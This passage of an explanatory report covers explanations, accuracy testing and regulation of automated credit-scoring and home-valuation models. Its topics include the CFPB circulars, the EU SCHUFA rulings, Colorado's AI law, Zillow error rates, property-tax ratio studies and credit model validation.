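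More recent studies have looked at whether an honest lender would get the same explanation twice. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, repeatedly trained a model of credit card default and compared how the inputs ranked by importance each time. The rankings were fairly stable for the most and least important inputs, but less so for those in the middle. Notices list only about four reasons. An applicant can probably rely on the first, but the third or fourth might have been different if the lender had trained the same model again.

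*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) tested models that account for how much the lender would lose on each loan. On four public datasets, these models saved lenders money but gave less stable SHAP and LIME explanations than ordinary models. The gap grew as defaults became rarer in the data, which is worrying because most borrowers repay.

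These studies measure whether explanations are consistent, but a consistent explanation can still be wrong. The best protection may be to use a simpler model where it predicts about as well as a complex one, so that the lender can read the reasons directly from the model's structure.

### The CFPB circulars and their withdrawal

US law did not exempt lenders that used complex models from giving reasons for a refusal. The CFPB confirmed this in two circulars, which explain how it reads existing law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) covered lenders whose algorithms prevented them from identifying the specific reasons for a refusal. They still had to give those reasons, so a lender that could not explain its model's decisions could not lawfully use the model to refuse people.

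Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023, and the CFPB (2024) later published the full text in the Federal Register. Under the circular, lenders could not tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms if it was not the real reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be good enough either, and the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission had alleged that the card company CompuCredit limited people's credit partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

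The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025). It now wanted to issue guidance only when that was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement. It also did not think anyone had relied on the documents enough to justify keeping them. The agency did not argue that the legal interpretation in either circular was wrong, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

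The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, points out that withdrawing the circulars did not change any statute, regulation or official interpretation (NCLC, 2025). The official interpretation of Regulation B still requires lenders to disclose their actual reasons, however odd, and to include every principal one, so a lender that can't identify its reasons can't comply. A CFPB rule that took effect in July 2026 changed other parts of Regulation B, including by removing disparate impact (the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification), according to a summary on Mondaq, but it kept the duty to give reasons.

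Lenders no longer have an official statement that "purchasing history" is too vague a reason, and the agency that wrote it has promised to do less enforcement. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can still act, applicants can sue under ECOA, and courts can adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive. But an applicant who receives a vague reason cannot easily find out that a more specific one existed, so private lawsuits seem unlikely to replace regulators' inspections.

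### The European Court's rulings on credit scores

EU law addresses the same problem through data protection rules. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15, people subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was unclear how these rules applied when one company calculated a score and another refused the loan.

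The Court of Justice of the EU decided SCHUFA (C-634/21) on December 7, 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau whose scores estimate the probability that a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a person the court called OQ after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to share the data it held and delete the data OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors it used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

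SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank were treated as making a decision, the bureau would owe no explanation and the bank would usually be unable to give one, because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The ruling did not depend on whether the model used machine learning.

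In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice explained what information people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a person known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that CK was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to do so. CK challenged the refusal, and the court hearing the case referred it to the Court of Justice.

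The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula or algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The applicant in the machine-learning example would be told that low balances would have cut the predicted risk from 24% to 10%. This explanation depends on a stated change instead of a baseline that the lender chooses, and is more useful than the bare factor names that Regulation B allows.

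The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets to withhold explanations. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. Instead, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This procedure seems fair, because someone other than the company decides whether the secret is genuine, and the company does not have to publish its model. But it is slow. An Austrian court had already ruled in CK's dispute over a €10 contract in 2019.

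### Newer EU rights to an explanation

The SCHUFA ruling leaves out some borrowers. If a bank weighs a score against other evidence and does not draw strongly on it, the bureau may not have made a decision, and applicants can rarely see how much weight the bank gave the score. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) avoids this problem. Its right to an explanation applies whenever the lender's assessment of whether someone can repay involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the decision. The borrower can ask for human intervention, which includes:

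- a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to express their own view
- a review of the assessment and the decision

A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and that they have these rights. The directive required member states to apply their national versions from November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. The duty falls on the lender, so it will work well only if lenders' contracts require bureaus to supply the necessary information.

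Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organization makes on the basis of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it will probably add little to the directive for ordinary consumer loans. It could matter more for mortgages, although an older statistical model might not count as AI.

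The date Article 86 takes effect is also open to argument. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set it as August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay covered the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Under such a delay, a lender could argue that the right to an explanation exists but does not yet apply to any system.

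### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205), signed in May 2024, would have created one of the strongest duties to explain in the United States, but it never took effect. A company that used a high-risk AI system to make an adverse decision about a person's loan, job, home or insurance would have had to state the principal reasons, how far and in what way the system contributed, and which data it used. Legislators moved the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and a lawsuit followed. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27.

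The governor signed a replacement on May 14 that applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the new law drops the earlier act's impact assessments and its duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and relies mainly on disclosure.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a lender to send a person a plain-language explanation within 30 days if an automated system materially influences an adverse decision about them. The explanation must describe the decision and the system's role in it, and tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data used. Unlike the 2024 act, the new law does not expressly require the principal reasons for the decision. However, it covers more technology than the 2024 act, because it applies to any technology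 that uses computation on personal data to produce scores or predictions that guide decisions about people, including ordinary scorecards as well as machine learning.

A lender can use the federal notice to comply with Colorado's law, but only if it also contains what that law requires. A standard letter that gives four reason codes but doesn't mention an automated system would presumably fall short, although the lender could add a short statement. The AFSA (2026), a trade group for lenders, welcomed draft rules that spell out when a federal notice is sufficient. The state attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, the day the law takes effect.

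People can also ask for corrections to inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for a human to reconsider the decision, but they cannot demand a correction to the score itself. Lenders may withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so, but no authority automatically checks the claim, whereas in the EU one must. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible.

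The sharpest dispute over the rules is about whether companies must disclose the score itself. Under the October 6 draft, people who request their data would also receive the system's final score or ranking. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. It wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind the score. The objection is weak for credit bureau scores, which the FCRA already requires lenders to disclose after a refusal. It is stronger for a lender's private scores, but the act the rules implement already excludes fraud prevention from the decisions it covers, and one person's score reveals little about a model with hundreds of inputs.

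## Measuring the error in automated home values

Zillow's Zestimate is the best-known automated valuation model (AVM), but lenders and tax assessors also use AVMs, so these estimates affect loans and tax bills as well as asking prices. Home values are easier to check than most reference numbers because millions of homes sell every year, and each sale price can be compared with the estimate. It is harder to decide which sales to compare and how to summarize the errors.

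### How an AVM arrives at a price

The simplest AVMs adjust the prices of comparable sales, as an appraiser does. Suppose a similar house nearby sold a year ago for $380,000, local prices have since risen by 4%, and the house being valued has 100 more square feet, which local buyers value at about $150 each. The rise in prices brings the figure to $395,200, and the extra space adds $15,000, so the estimate is $410,200.

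Older statistical models work out these adjustments from thousands of sales. A hedonic regression estimates what each feature adds to the price, such as the $150 per square foot. A repeat-sales index estimates how far prices have moved by comparing homes that sold more than once. Machine-learning models such as Zillow's can estimate both together and let the value of an extra bedroom vary with the neighborhood or the size of the house.

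All of these methods depend on records. Hamilton-Chadwick (2025), writing for the bank Westpac, explains that New Zealand's online tools miss an added bedroom until the local council updates its files, and are less accurate where few homes have sold recently or prices are changing fast. The tools also use the same information, so their estimates tend to be close together, and similar figures from three websites are weaker evidence of a home's value than they seem.

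### Ways to state the error

Suppose an AVM valued five homes shortly before they sold.

| Home | Estimate | Sale price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $196,000 | $200,000 | −2% |
| B | $309,000 | $300,000 | +3% |
| C | $235,000 | $250,000 | −6% |
| D | $436,000 | $400,000 | +9% |
| E | $195,000 | $150,000 | +30% |

The median error, 6% here, is the middle figure when the errors are ranked by size, ignoring whether the estimates were too high or too low. Companies also report the share of estimates within 10% of the sale price, which is 80% here. Neither figure would change if the estimate for home E had been 60% too high instead of 30%. Neither shows the direction of the errors, and two of the three largest here are overestimates.

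The hit rate is the percentage of homes for which the model gives an estimate. Zillow has data on more than 124 million US homes and publishes estimates for 116 million, a hit rate of about 94%. An error rate means little without the hit rate, because a company can improve its error rate by withholding estimates for the homes that are hardest to value. Suppose a model values 1,000 homes and gets 620 of them, or 62%, within 10%. If the company drops the 200 homes it is least sure about, and only 60 of those were within 10%, its score rises to 560 out of 800, or 70%, although no estimate has improved.

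Median errors and hit rates describe a model's record across many homes. Lenders also need to know how uncertain the estimate is for a particular home, so many AVMs supply a forecast standard deviation, the model's prediction of how widely its percentage error is likely to spread for that home. Lenders often use it in a cascade, a set of rules for switching to another AVM if the first gives no value or its estimate is too uncertain.

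### What the uncertainty means for a loan

Suppose an AVM values a home at $400,000 with a forecast standard deviation of 8%, or $32,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value has about a two-in-three chance of being within one standard deviation, between $368,000 and $432,000, and about a 95% chance of being between $336,000 and $464,000.

A lender can use the same figures to work out the risk on a loan. A $320,000 loan is 80% of the estimated value. It would exceed 90% of the true value if the home were worth less than $320,000 ÷ 0.9, which is $355,556. That is $44,444 below the estimate:

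($355,556 − $400,000) ÷ $32,000 = −1.39 standard deviations

On a bell curve, about 8% of cases fall that far below the middle. With a forecast standard deviation of 16%, the chance would be about 24% for the same estimate and loan. A lender that looked only at the $400,000 would treat the two loans as equally safe.

This calculation is reliable only if the forecast standard deviation is accurate, which a lender can check. If it is, about two-thirds of sale prices should fall within one standard deviation of the estimate. If only half do, the forecast standard deviation is too small.

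The bell curve is also an assumption, and Zillow's published figures suggest that it fits home-value errors poorly overall. Zillow's median error for homes that are not for sale was 7.01% in July 2025. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 5% of estimates would be more than 20% away from the sale price, but the actual share was 16.8%. Part of the gap arises because the national figures mix homes that are easy to value with homes that are hard to value, so they don't prove that bell curves fail for individual homes. Still, a national median is a poor basis for estimating the chance of a very large miss.

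Zillow shows the public a range instead of a standard deviation. Its example is a home valued at $260,503 with a range of $226,638 to $307,394, or 13% below the estimate to 18% above it. Zillow predicts that the sale price will fall within this range but gives no probability, so a reader can't tell whether to expect prices outside it one time in three or one time in twenty.

### Why errors look smaller on listed homes

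A model that uses the asking price, as Zillow's does, can estimate a home's value much more easily once the home is for sale, because the owner and the agent have seen the house and chosen a price close to what they expect to get. A program that only copied the asking price would probably look quite accurate on listed homes, but it would be useless to anyone who hadn't yet listed.

The difference is large for both of the biggest US websites.

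| Website and date | Median error, listed homes | Median error, other homes |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow, August 2026 | 1.78% | 7.20% |
| Zillow, July 2025 | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Redfin, June 2025 | 1.93% | 7.38% |

The 2026 figures come from *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, a page by Firks, an Illinois estate agent. The Redfin figures come from Real Estate Witch's *Redfin vs. Zillow Estimate*. On a $400,000 home, Zillow's latest rates amount to a typical error of about $7,000 with a listing and $29,000 without one. The second figure applies to an owner deciding whether to sell because, as Firks points out, a seller's house counts as off-market until the day it is listed.

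In an older Redfin test of more than 5,000 sales of listed homes, Redfin's own median error was 2.06%, compared with 5.95% for Zillow and 10.26% for Homes.com. Zillow has since become about as accurate as Redfin on listed homes. Its model has improved, but the asking price probably explains much of the gain, because Zillow's error on unlisted homes is still about four times as large.

After a home has been listed for a full year, Zillow switches it back to its off-market method and warns that this can open a large gap between the estimate and the asking price. The estimate changes because the model uses different information, even though the house is the same.

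Zillow has said that tests of automated valuation models normally compare the estimate from before a home is listed with the final price. This is the better test, even though the published estimate can still influence the price.

The national figures also hide large differences between places. These are Zillow's figures for July 2025.

| Area | Median error, listed | Median error, off-market | Off-market estimates within 10% | Off-market estimates within 20% |
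|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 1.23% | 4.27% | 80% | 93% |
| United States | 1.83% | 7.01% | 63% | 83% |
| Pittsburgh | 2.39% | 11.37% | 46% | 70% |
| Vermont | 2.43% | 12.03% | 44% | 68% |

Las Vegas has many similar, fairly new houses, which probably makes it easier to value than Pittsburgh, where houses are older and more varied. Vermont has few sales on which to base estimates, and nearly a third of Zillow's off-market estimates there miss by more than 20%, or more than $60,000 on a $300,000 home. Redfin's errors follow the same pattern, with a median off-market error of 12.89% in Maine, according to Clever Real Estate's *How Accurate Is a Redfin Home Value Estimate?*

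### The US rule on AVMs in mortgage lending

Zillow and Redfin publish their error rates voluntarily. In mortgage lending, the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act told federal regulators to write quality standards for AVMs, and six agencies finished the job in August 2024. The rule took effect on October 1, 2025. The text, in the eCFR's *Quality control standards*, the government's online compilation of regulations, is one sentence long. It requires companies to have policies, practices, procedures and control systems designed to:

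- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- keep anyone from manipulating the data
- try to prevent conflicts of interest
- make it mandatory to test and review random samples
- comply with nondiscrimination laws

Congress chose the first four, and the agencies added the last. The agencies explained their choices in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), where they also answered about 50 public comments.

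The conflict-of-interest factor deals with the risk that staff will shop around for a high estimate. Suppose a loan officer who earns a commission gets estimates from three AVMs and uses the highest. If the AVMs are unbiased and their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 8%, the highest estimate for a $400,000 home will be about $27,000 too high on average. Real AVMs share much of their data, so the gain from shopping around is probably smaller. A lender can avoid the problem by fixing the order of its cascade in advance.

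#### Companies and decisions the rule covers

The rule applies to mortgage originators, which are people and companies paid to take mortgage applications, help borrowers get a mortgage or negotiate its terms. It also applies to secondary market issuers, which bundle mortgages into securities. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the largest of these. Small lenders are not exempt. The rule does not cover companies that build AVMs, and the agencies expect lenders to use contracts to get what they need from those companies.

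The home must be the borrower's principal dwelling and have one to four units. The rule therefore excludes vacation homes, but it can cover a manufactured home that someone lives in. It can also cover a business-purpose loan if the owner's main home secures it, which surprises some lenders, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025).

Companies must follow the rule when they use an AVM to decide whether to make, change or end a mortgage and on what terms, including when they cut the limit on a home equity line of credit. Issuers of mortgage-backed securities must also follow it when they use an AVM to waive an appraisal or prepare disclosures for a new security.

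Three uses are excluded:

- monitoring the value of homes behind existing loans
- reviewing a valuation that someone has already completed
- a licensed appraiser's use of an AVM in preparing an appraisal, because the appraiser must be able to support the conclusion without it

Because the rule excludes reviews, it can cover one use of an AVM and not another on the same loan. The rule applies if a lender uses the model's $400,000 estimate to set the size of the loan, but not if the lender uses it to check an appraiser's $400,000 valuation. Some commenters objected that AVMs used for reviews should help catch discriminatory appraisals, and so should meet the same standards. The agencies replied that the law covers models that determine a home's value, and that a review doesn't determine it.

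AVMs probably matter most in appraisal waivers. A lender sends Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac the contract price, or its own estimate of value if the borrower is refinancing. The company runs the figure through its internal models and, if the result is within its limits, offers to take the loan without an appraisal. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, rather than the lender, must then meet the standards because it used the AVM to make the decision. Lenders had told the agencies that they couldn't check these models because the two companies keep their data and testing private.

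Appraisal waivers may become more common. McNamara (2026) reported in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* in September that lenders were turning to them because a new appraisal report format, mandatory from November 2, was expected to shrink an aging pool of appraisers.

#### No accuracy threshold and no public results

The rule sets no minimum accuracy for an AVM. A lender whose model has a median error of 5% and one whose model has a median error of 12% can both comply if they have suitable procedures. Neither has to publish its error rate or routinely report it.

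Most commenters supported this approach. The agencies argued that models change quickly, lenders differ in size and risk, and detailed requirements would soon be out of date. A minority wanted minimum standards for testing, or standardized confidence scores so that lenders could compare AVMs. Several proposed an independent body to test AVMs for accuracy and racial bias. The agencies said lenders could use such a body but did not create one.

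The case against a single accuracy threshold is fairly strong. If regulators had capped the median error at 8%, a model with Zillow's off-market results could have been used in Las Vegas but not in Vermont, where appraisers may also be scarcer. But that doesn't justify keeping test results private. One industry commenter told the agencies that testing is inexpensive and that independent firms already do it. If so, lenders or vendors could publish error rates by area at little cost, showing borrowers and regulators where a model works badly.

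The testing requirement is also hard for a small lender to meet alone. Suppose a credit union makes 40 loans a year using an AVM that gets 63% of values within 10%. In the credit union's own sample, that share could easily fall anywhere from 48% to 78% by chance, so it couldn't tell a good model from a mediocre one. Home equity loans also have no sale price, so the lender would have to order appraisals for comparison. The agencies accept that a lender need not do its own testing if it has a sound way to judge the vendor's tests, but it should not rely only on the vendor's word. Small lenders will probably depend on vendors' results. The CFPB's *Quality control standards for automated valuation models* offers them a compliance guide.

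The nondiscrimination factor has similar problems. It requires compliance with "applicable" laws, so its requirements weaken when those laws do, even if no one amends the rule. For example, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in 2026. But the Fair Housing Act also covers home valuations, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims, so a lender that stopped testing for unequal results would still be taking a legal risk.

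The rule has no penalties of its own. Mayer Brown notes that the agencies can use their existing powers, such as fines and enforcement actions. The CFPB rejected a commenter's fear that borrowers could sue for damages under the Truth in Lending Act, saying the rule comes from a different statute.

### The borrower's right to a copy

An older rule, Regulation B, requires lenders to give applicants for a first mortgage on a home a copy of every written valuation developed for the application, including those produced by an AVM. The lender must send it promptly, and at least three business days before the loan closes unless the applicant agrees to receive it later. The right applies even if the lender refuses the loan, so refused applicants can check whether the model had, for example, the wrong number of bedrooms.

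The copy need not explain how the model works or how accurate it is. The right also has two gaps where AVMs do much of the work:

- It covers only first mortgages. Someone who already has a mortgage and applies for a home equity loan is protected by the quality standards but has no right to a copy.
- It covers only lenders. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac waives an appraisal, its AVM may have decided that the price was acceptable, but the borrower has no right to that figure if the lender never received it.

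One commenter asked the agencies to make the two companies disclose any valuation used for a waiver, but the agencies said this was outside the rule's scope. The gap seems hard to justify, because a buyer about to overpay would benefit from the figure more than anyone else involved. The companies could reasonably worry that lenders would use the valuation to learn the highest price a waiver allows, but they could address this by sending it only after the waiver decision.

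### How assessors test their values for property tax

Local governments in the United States value homes to tax them, and for decades they have had a standard way to test those values, called a ratio study. The assessor divides the assessed value of each recently sold home by its sale price. If every ratio is the same, every owner pays the same share of their home's value, whatever that ratio is.

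Suppose an assessor values three homes as follows.

| Home | Sale price | Assessed value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1.00 |
| Medium | $200,000 | $180,000 | 0.90 |
| Large | $400,000 | $320,000 | 0.80 |
| Total | $700,000 | $600,000 | 0.857 |

The coefficient of dispersion measures how much the ratios vary. The median ratio is 0.90, and the three ratios differ from it by 0.10, 0 and 0.10, an average of 0.067. Dividing that average by the median and multiplying by 100 gives a coefficient of 7.4, so the ratios differ from the median by about 7.4% on average.

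The price-related differential shows whether cheap or expensive homes have higher ratios. It is the average ratio divided by the ratio of the totals:

0.90 ÷ 0.857 = 1.05

A price-related differential above 1 suggests that assessments are regressive, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay tax on a larger share of their home's value. In its 2013 standard, the International Association of Assessing Officers, the profession's main body, recommended a coefficient of dispersion between 5 and 15 for single-family homes and a price-related differential between 0.98 and 1.03. The three homes fall within the recommended range for the coefficient but not for the differential.

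An assessor therefore needs both tests. If the ratios were reversed, with the small home assessed at $80,000 and the large one at $400,000, the coefficient would still be 7.4, but the differential would fall to 0.95 and the owner of the large home would overpay instead of the owner of the small one.

If the town needs to raise $6,000 in property tax from these three homes, the owners would pay $1,000, $1,800 and $3,200 under the assessments in the table. If all three ratios were equal, they would pay $857, $1,714 and $3,429. The owner of the cheapest home therefore pays about 17% too much, and the owner of the most expensive home pays $229 too little.

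Ratio studies have weaknesses too. Chance differences in sale price make assessments look slightly more regressive than they are. Two identical houses worth $200,000 might sell for $180,000 and $220,000 because one seller was in a hurry. If the assessor correctly values both at $200,000, the differential is 1.01 even though the assessments are fair. An assessor can also cheat by changing the assessed value of each sold home to match its sale price, which hides the errors in the values of unsold homes. This is one reason the coefficient has a lower limit of 5, since sale prices vary too much for an honest assessor to do much better. Property websites have a similar problem, because their accuracy on listed homes is a poor guide to their accuracy on other homes.

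### Cook County's open model

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, became the best-known example of regressive assessment after the *Chicago Tribune* reported in 2017 that its assessor had been overvaluing cheap homes and undervaluing expensive ones. In *Reassessing the Property Tax* (2021), the University of Chicago economist Christopher Berry used millions of sales across the country and found that the cheapest tenth of homes in a jurisdiction were taxed at more than twice the effective rate of the most expensive tenth.

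Fritz Kaegi took office as Cook County assessor in December 2018, and the office now publishes the code for its residential model online. The model uses machine learning, combining many decision trees that each split homes into groups by features such as size, age and location. The office has also released software that calculates the coefficient of dispersion and the price-related differential.

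Publishing the code lets outsiders see which features the model uses, check that race isn't one of them, and test whether another design would produce fairer results. Borrowers can't do this with Fannie Mae's AVM. But outsiders can't tell from the code whether the county's record of a house is wrong, and the code doesn't determine the final tax bill, because owners can appeal and a separate board can change the value. Testing whether the results are fair still requires a ratio study, which compares assessments with sale prices and would work just as well if the code were secret.

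### Errors in majority-Black neighborhoods

Researchers disagree about whether AVMs are less accurate in Black neighborhoods, partly because they measure different things. An Urban Institute analysis, *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021), found larger errors in majority-Black neighborhoods than in majority-white ones and attributed them to consistently lower sale prices. A $15,000 error is 5% of the value of a $300,000 home but 10% of the value of a $150,000 home.

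The gap can still cause harm despite this explanation, because lenders set loan limits as a percentage of a home's value. If an estimate is 10% too high, a loan for 80% of the estimate is 88% of the home's actual value, whatever the price.

The AVM company Veros reached the opposite conclusion about its own model. According to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*, it found that the racial makeup of an area had no statistically significant effect on the median error, with estimated differences of a hundredth of a percentage point or less. Veros also adjusted for the age of the homes, the number of rooms and how often homes sold, which may explain part of the disagreement. If Black neighborhoods have older homes and older homes are harder to value, a study that adjusts for age will find no effect of race, even though owners there still get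 worse estimates. Veros also had an interest in the result, and its finding for one model doesn't show that others perform equally well.

Zhu, Neal and Young (2022) studied racial disparities in automated home values in *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods*. Mortgage Professional America's *Exhaustive study yielded no racial or ethnic bias, officials assert* quotes their possible causes of the disparities: missing data, racial disparities in the data that go into the models, and the modeling techniques. Better records would help with missing data, but more data would not fix a model trained on an unfair pattern in past prices.

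That last possibility is a problem for every test in this field, because they all treat the sale price as the true value. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property-tax assessment, acknowledges this and cites research in which homes in majority-Black neighborhoods were valued at as much as 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere. A model that reproduced those prices exactly would have no measured error.

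Whether a model should reproduce price gaps between neighborhoods depends on its use. Suppose two houses are identical, but one sells for $300,000 and the other, in a majority-Black neighborhood, sells for $231,000. If a tax model values both at $300,000, the second owner pays tax on $69,000 more than the house would sell for. If a lender's model values the second house at $231,000, it matches the market but limits how much the owner can borrow. A higher estimate can raise an owner's taxes but also let them borrow more, so an error rate that doesn't separate overvaluation from undervaluation is especially uninformative here.

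Human appraisers, the usual alternative to an AVM, have a similar problem. Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024), in a working paper from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, compared appraisals by the same appraisers and found that values below the contract price were at least 23% more likely in majority African American neighborhoods than in those with no African American residents. A second method, which used historical population shares to isolate the effect of race, gave an estimate of at least 13%. The effect shrank when appraisers had worked in the neighborhood before or when many others had recently done so, which suggests that lack of information was an important cause. An AVM might do better because it can use every recorded sale, but it also has less data where few homes sell.

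Developers can also correct for unequal results. *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* (2025) tested an algorithm that retrains a model under a fairness constraint. For one common machine-learning method, it reduced several measures of disparity between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. On some measures, the improvement was larger when the researchers defined groups by race and ethnicity together than by race alone, so the result depends on which groups a developer chooses to protect.

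## Testing credit-scoring models

Unlike a home value, which a single sale can show to be badly wrong, a credit score can't be judged by what one borrower does. If a lender estimates a borrower's chance of default at 2% and the borrower defaults, the estimate may still have been right, because a 2% chance means that about 2 in every 100 such borrowers default. Testers need thousands of borrowers, and they usually have to wait a year or two for some of them to fall behind.

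Validators review the model's design, measure its ranking power and calibration, and check whether either gets worse over time. At least some of them should be people who did not build the model.

### Reviewing the design

A reviewer first checks that the model predicts what the lender needs to know. Developers might define default as falling 90 days behind on any debt within two years, but a lender may want to know who will fall behind on a 30-year mortgage.

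The data need the same scrutiny, because lenders only see how people repay if they lend to them. If a bank has always refused applicants with a recent bankruptcy, it has no record of how they would have repaid, so the model's estimates for them are based on borrowers without a recent bankruptcy.

The reviewer also checks that each input affects the score in a sensible direction. For example, more missed payments should not lower the predicted risk. In a scorecard, the reviewer can read this from the points. In a machine-learning model, the reviewer has to change inputs and watch the output, use explanation software such as SHAP, or compare the model with a simpler one. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it shares with two other US bank regulators, treats interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as reasonable substitutes when reviewing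 the theory behind a model is impractical.

### Measuring ranking power and calibration

Lenders often report ranking power as a Gini coefficient, which is based on how often the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. If it does so 68% of the time, the Gini coefficient is 2 × 68% − 100%, or 36%. A coin toss would score zero. Testers should calculate it for borrowers whose data the developers did not use, preferably from a later period, since lenders will use the model on future applicants. A sharp fall from the original data to the later data suggests that the model learned quirks of its training sample, which is a particular risk with machine learning.

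Calibration needs a separate check. Suppose a lender gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. It should expect 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of:

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If a model correctly gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 should default, and the number should fall between about 172 and 228 in 95% of cases. If 300 default, that is 100 more than expected, or about seven standard deviations, so bad luck is not a believable explanation.

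That conclusion assumes that borrowers default independently, but a recession hurts many of them at once. Suppose the group's true default rate averages 2% but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. That variation gives the expected count a standard deviation of about 50, and the combined standard deviation is √(14² + 50²), or about 52. The 300 defaults are then less than two standard deviations above the average, which could happen in a bad year. The lender needs results from several years to tell a poorly calibrated model from a weak economy.

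Small lenders have too few borrowers to check predicted default rates against actual defaults, just as they have too few sales to test home values. A lender with 500 borrowers, each with a predicted 2% chance of default, would expect 10 defaults but could see 15 by chance even if the predictions were accurate.

Validators also need to check each range of scores separately, because errors in different ranges can cancel out.

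| Score range | Borrowers | Stated risk | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 75 |
| Low | 5,000 | 3% | 150 | 125 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 200 |

The model gets the total exactly right, but it underestimates high scorers' risk by a third and overestimates low scorers' risk. A lender that sets interest rates from these figures charges high scorers too little and low scorers too much.

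### Watching for change

A model can get worse without anyone altering it, because the applicants change. Lenders commonly track this with the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score range now with the share when the developers built the model:

Index = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

Suppose 30% of applicants had high scores, 40% middle and 30% low when the model was new, and the shares are now 20%, 40% and 40%. The population stability index is 0.07. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a small change and a value above 0.25 should be investigated. If the shares had moved to 10%, 40% and 50%, the index would be 0.32.

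The index is useful because lenders can calculate it without waiting for defaults. But it measures only the mix of scores, and a model can become inaccurate while the mix stays the same. During the Covid pandemic, for example, US law required lenders to keep reporting many borrowers with paused payments as up to date, so a clean record no longer meant quite what it had when developers built the models.

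### The 2026 guidance for US banks

Three US regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), supervise how banks test credit-scoring models. On April 17, 2026, they replaced the guidance that had shaped model testing at banks since 2011. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

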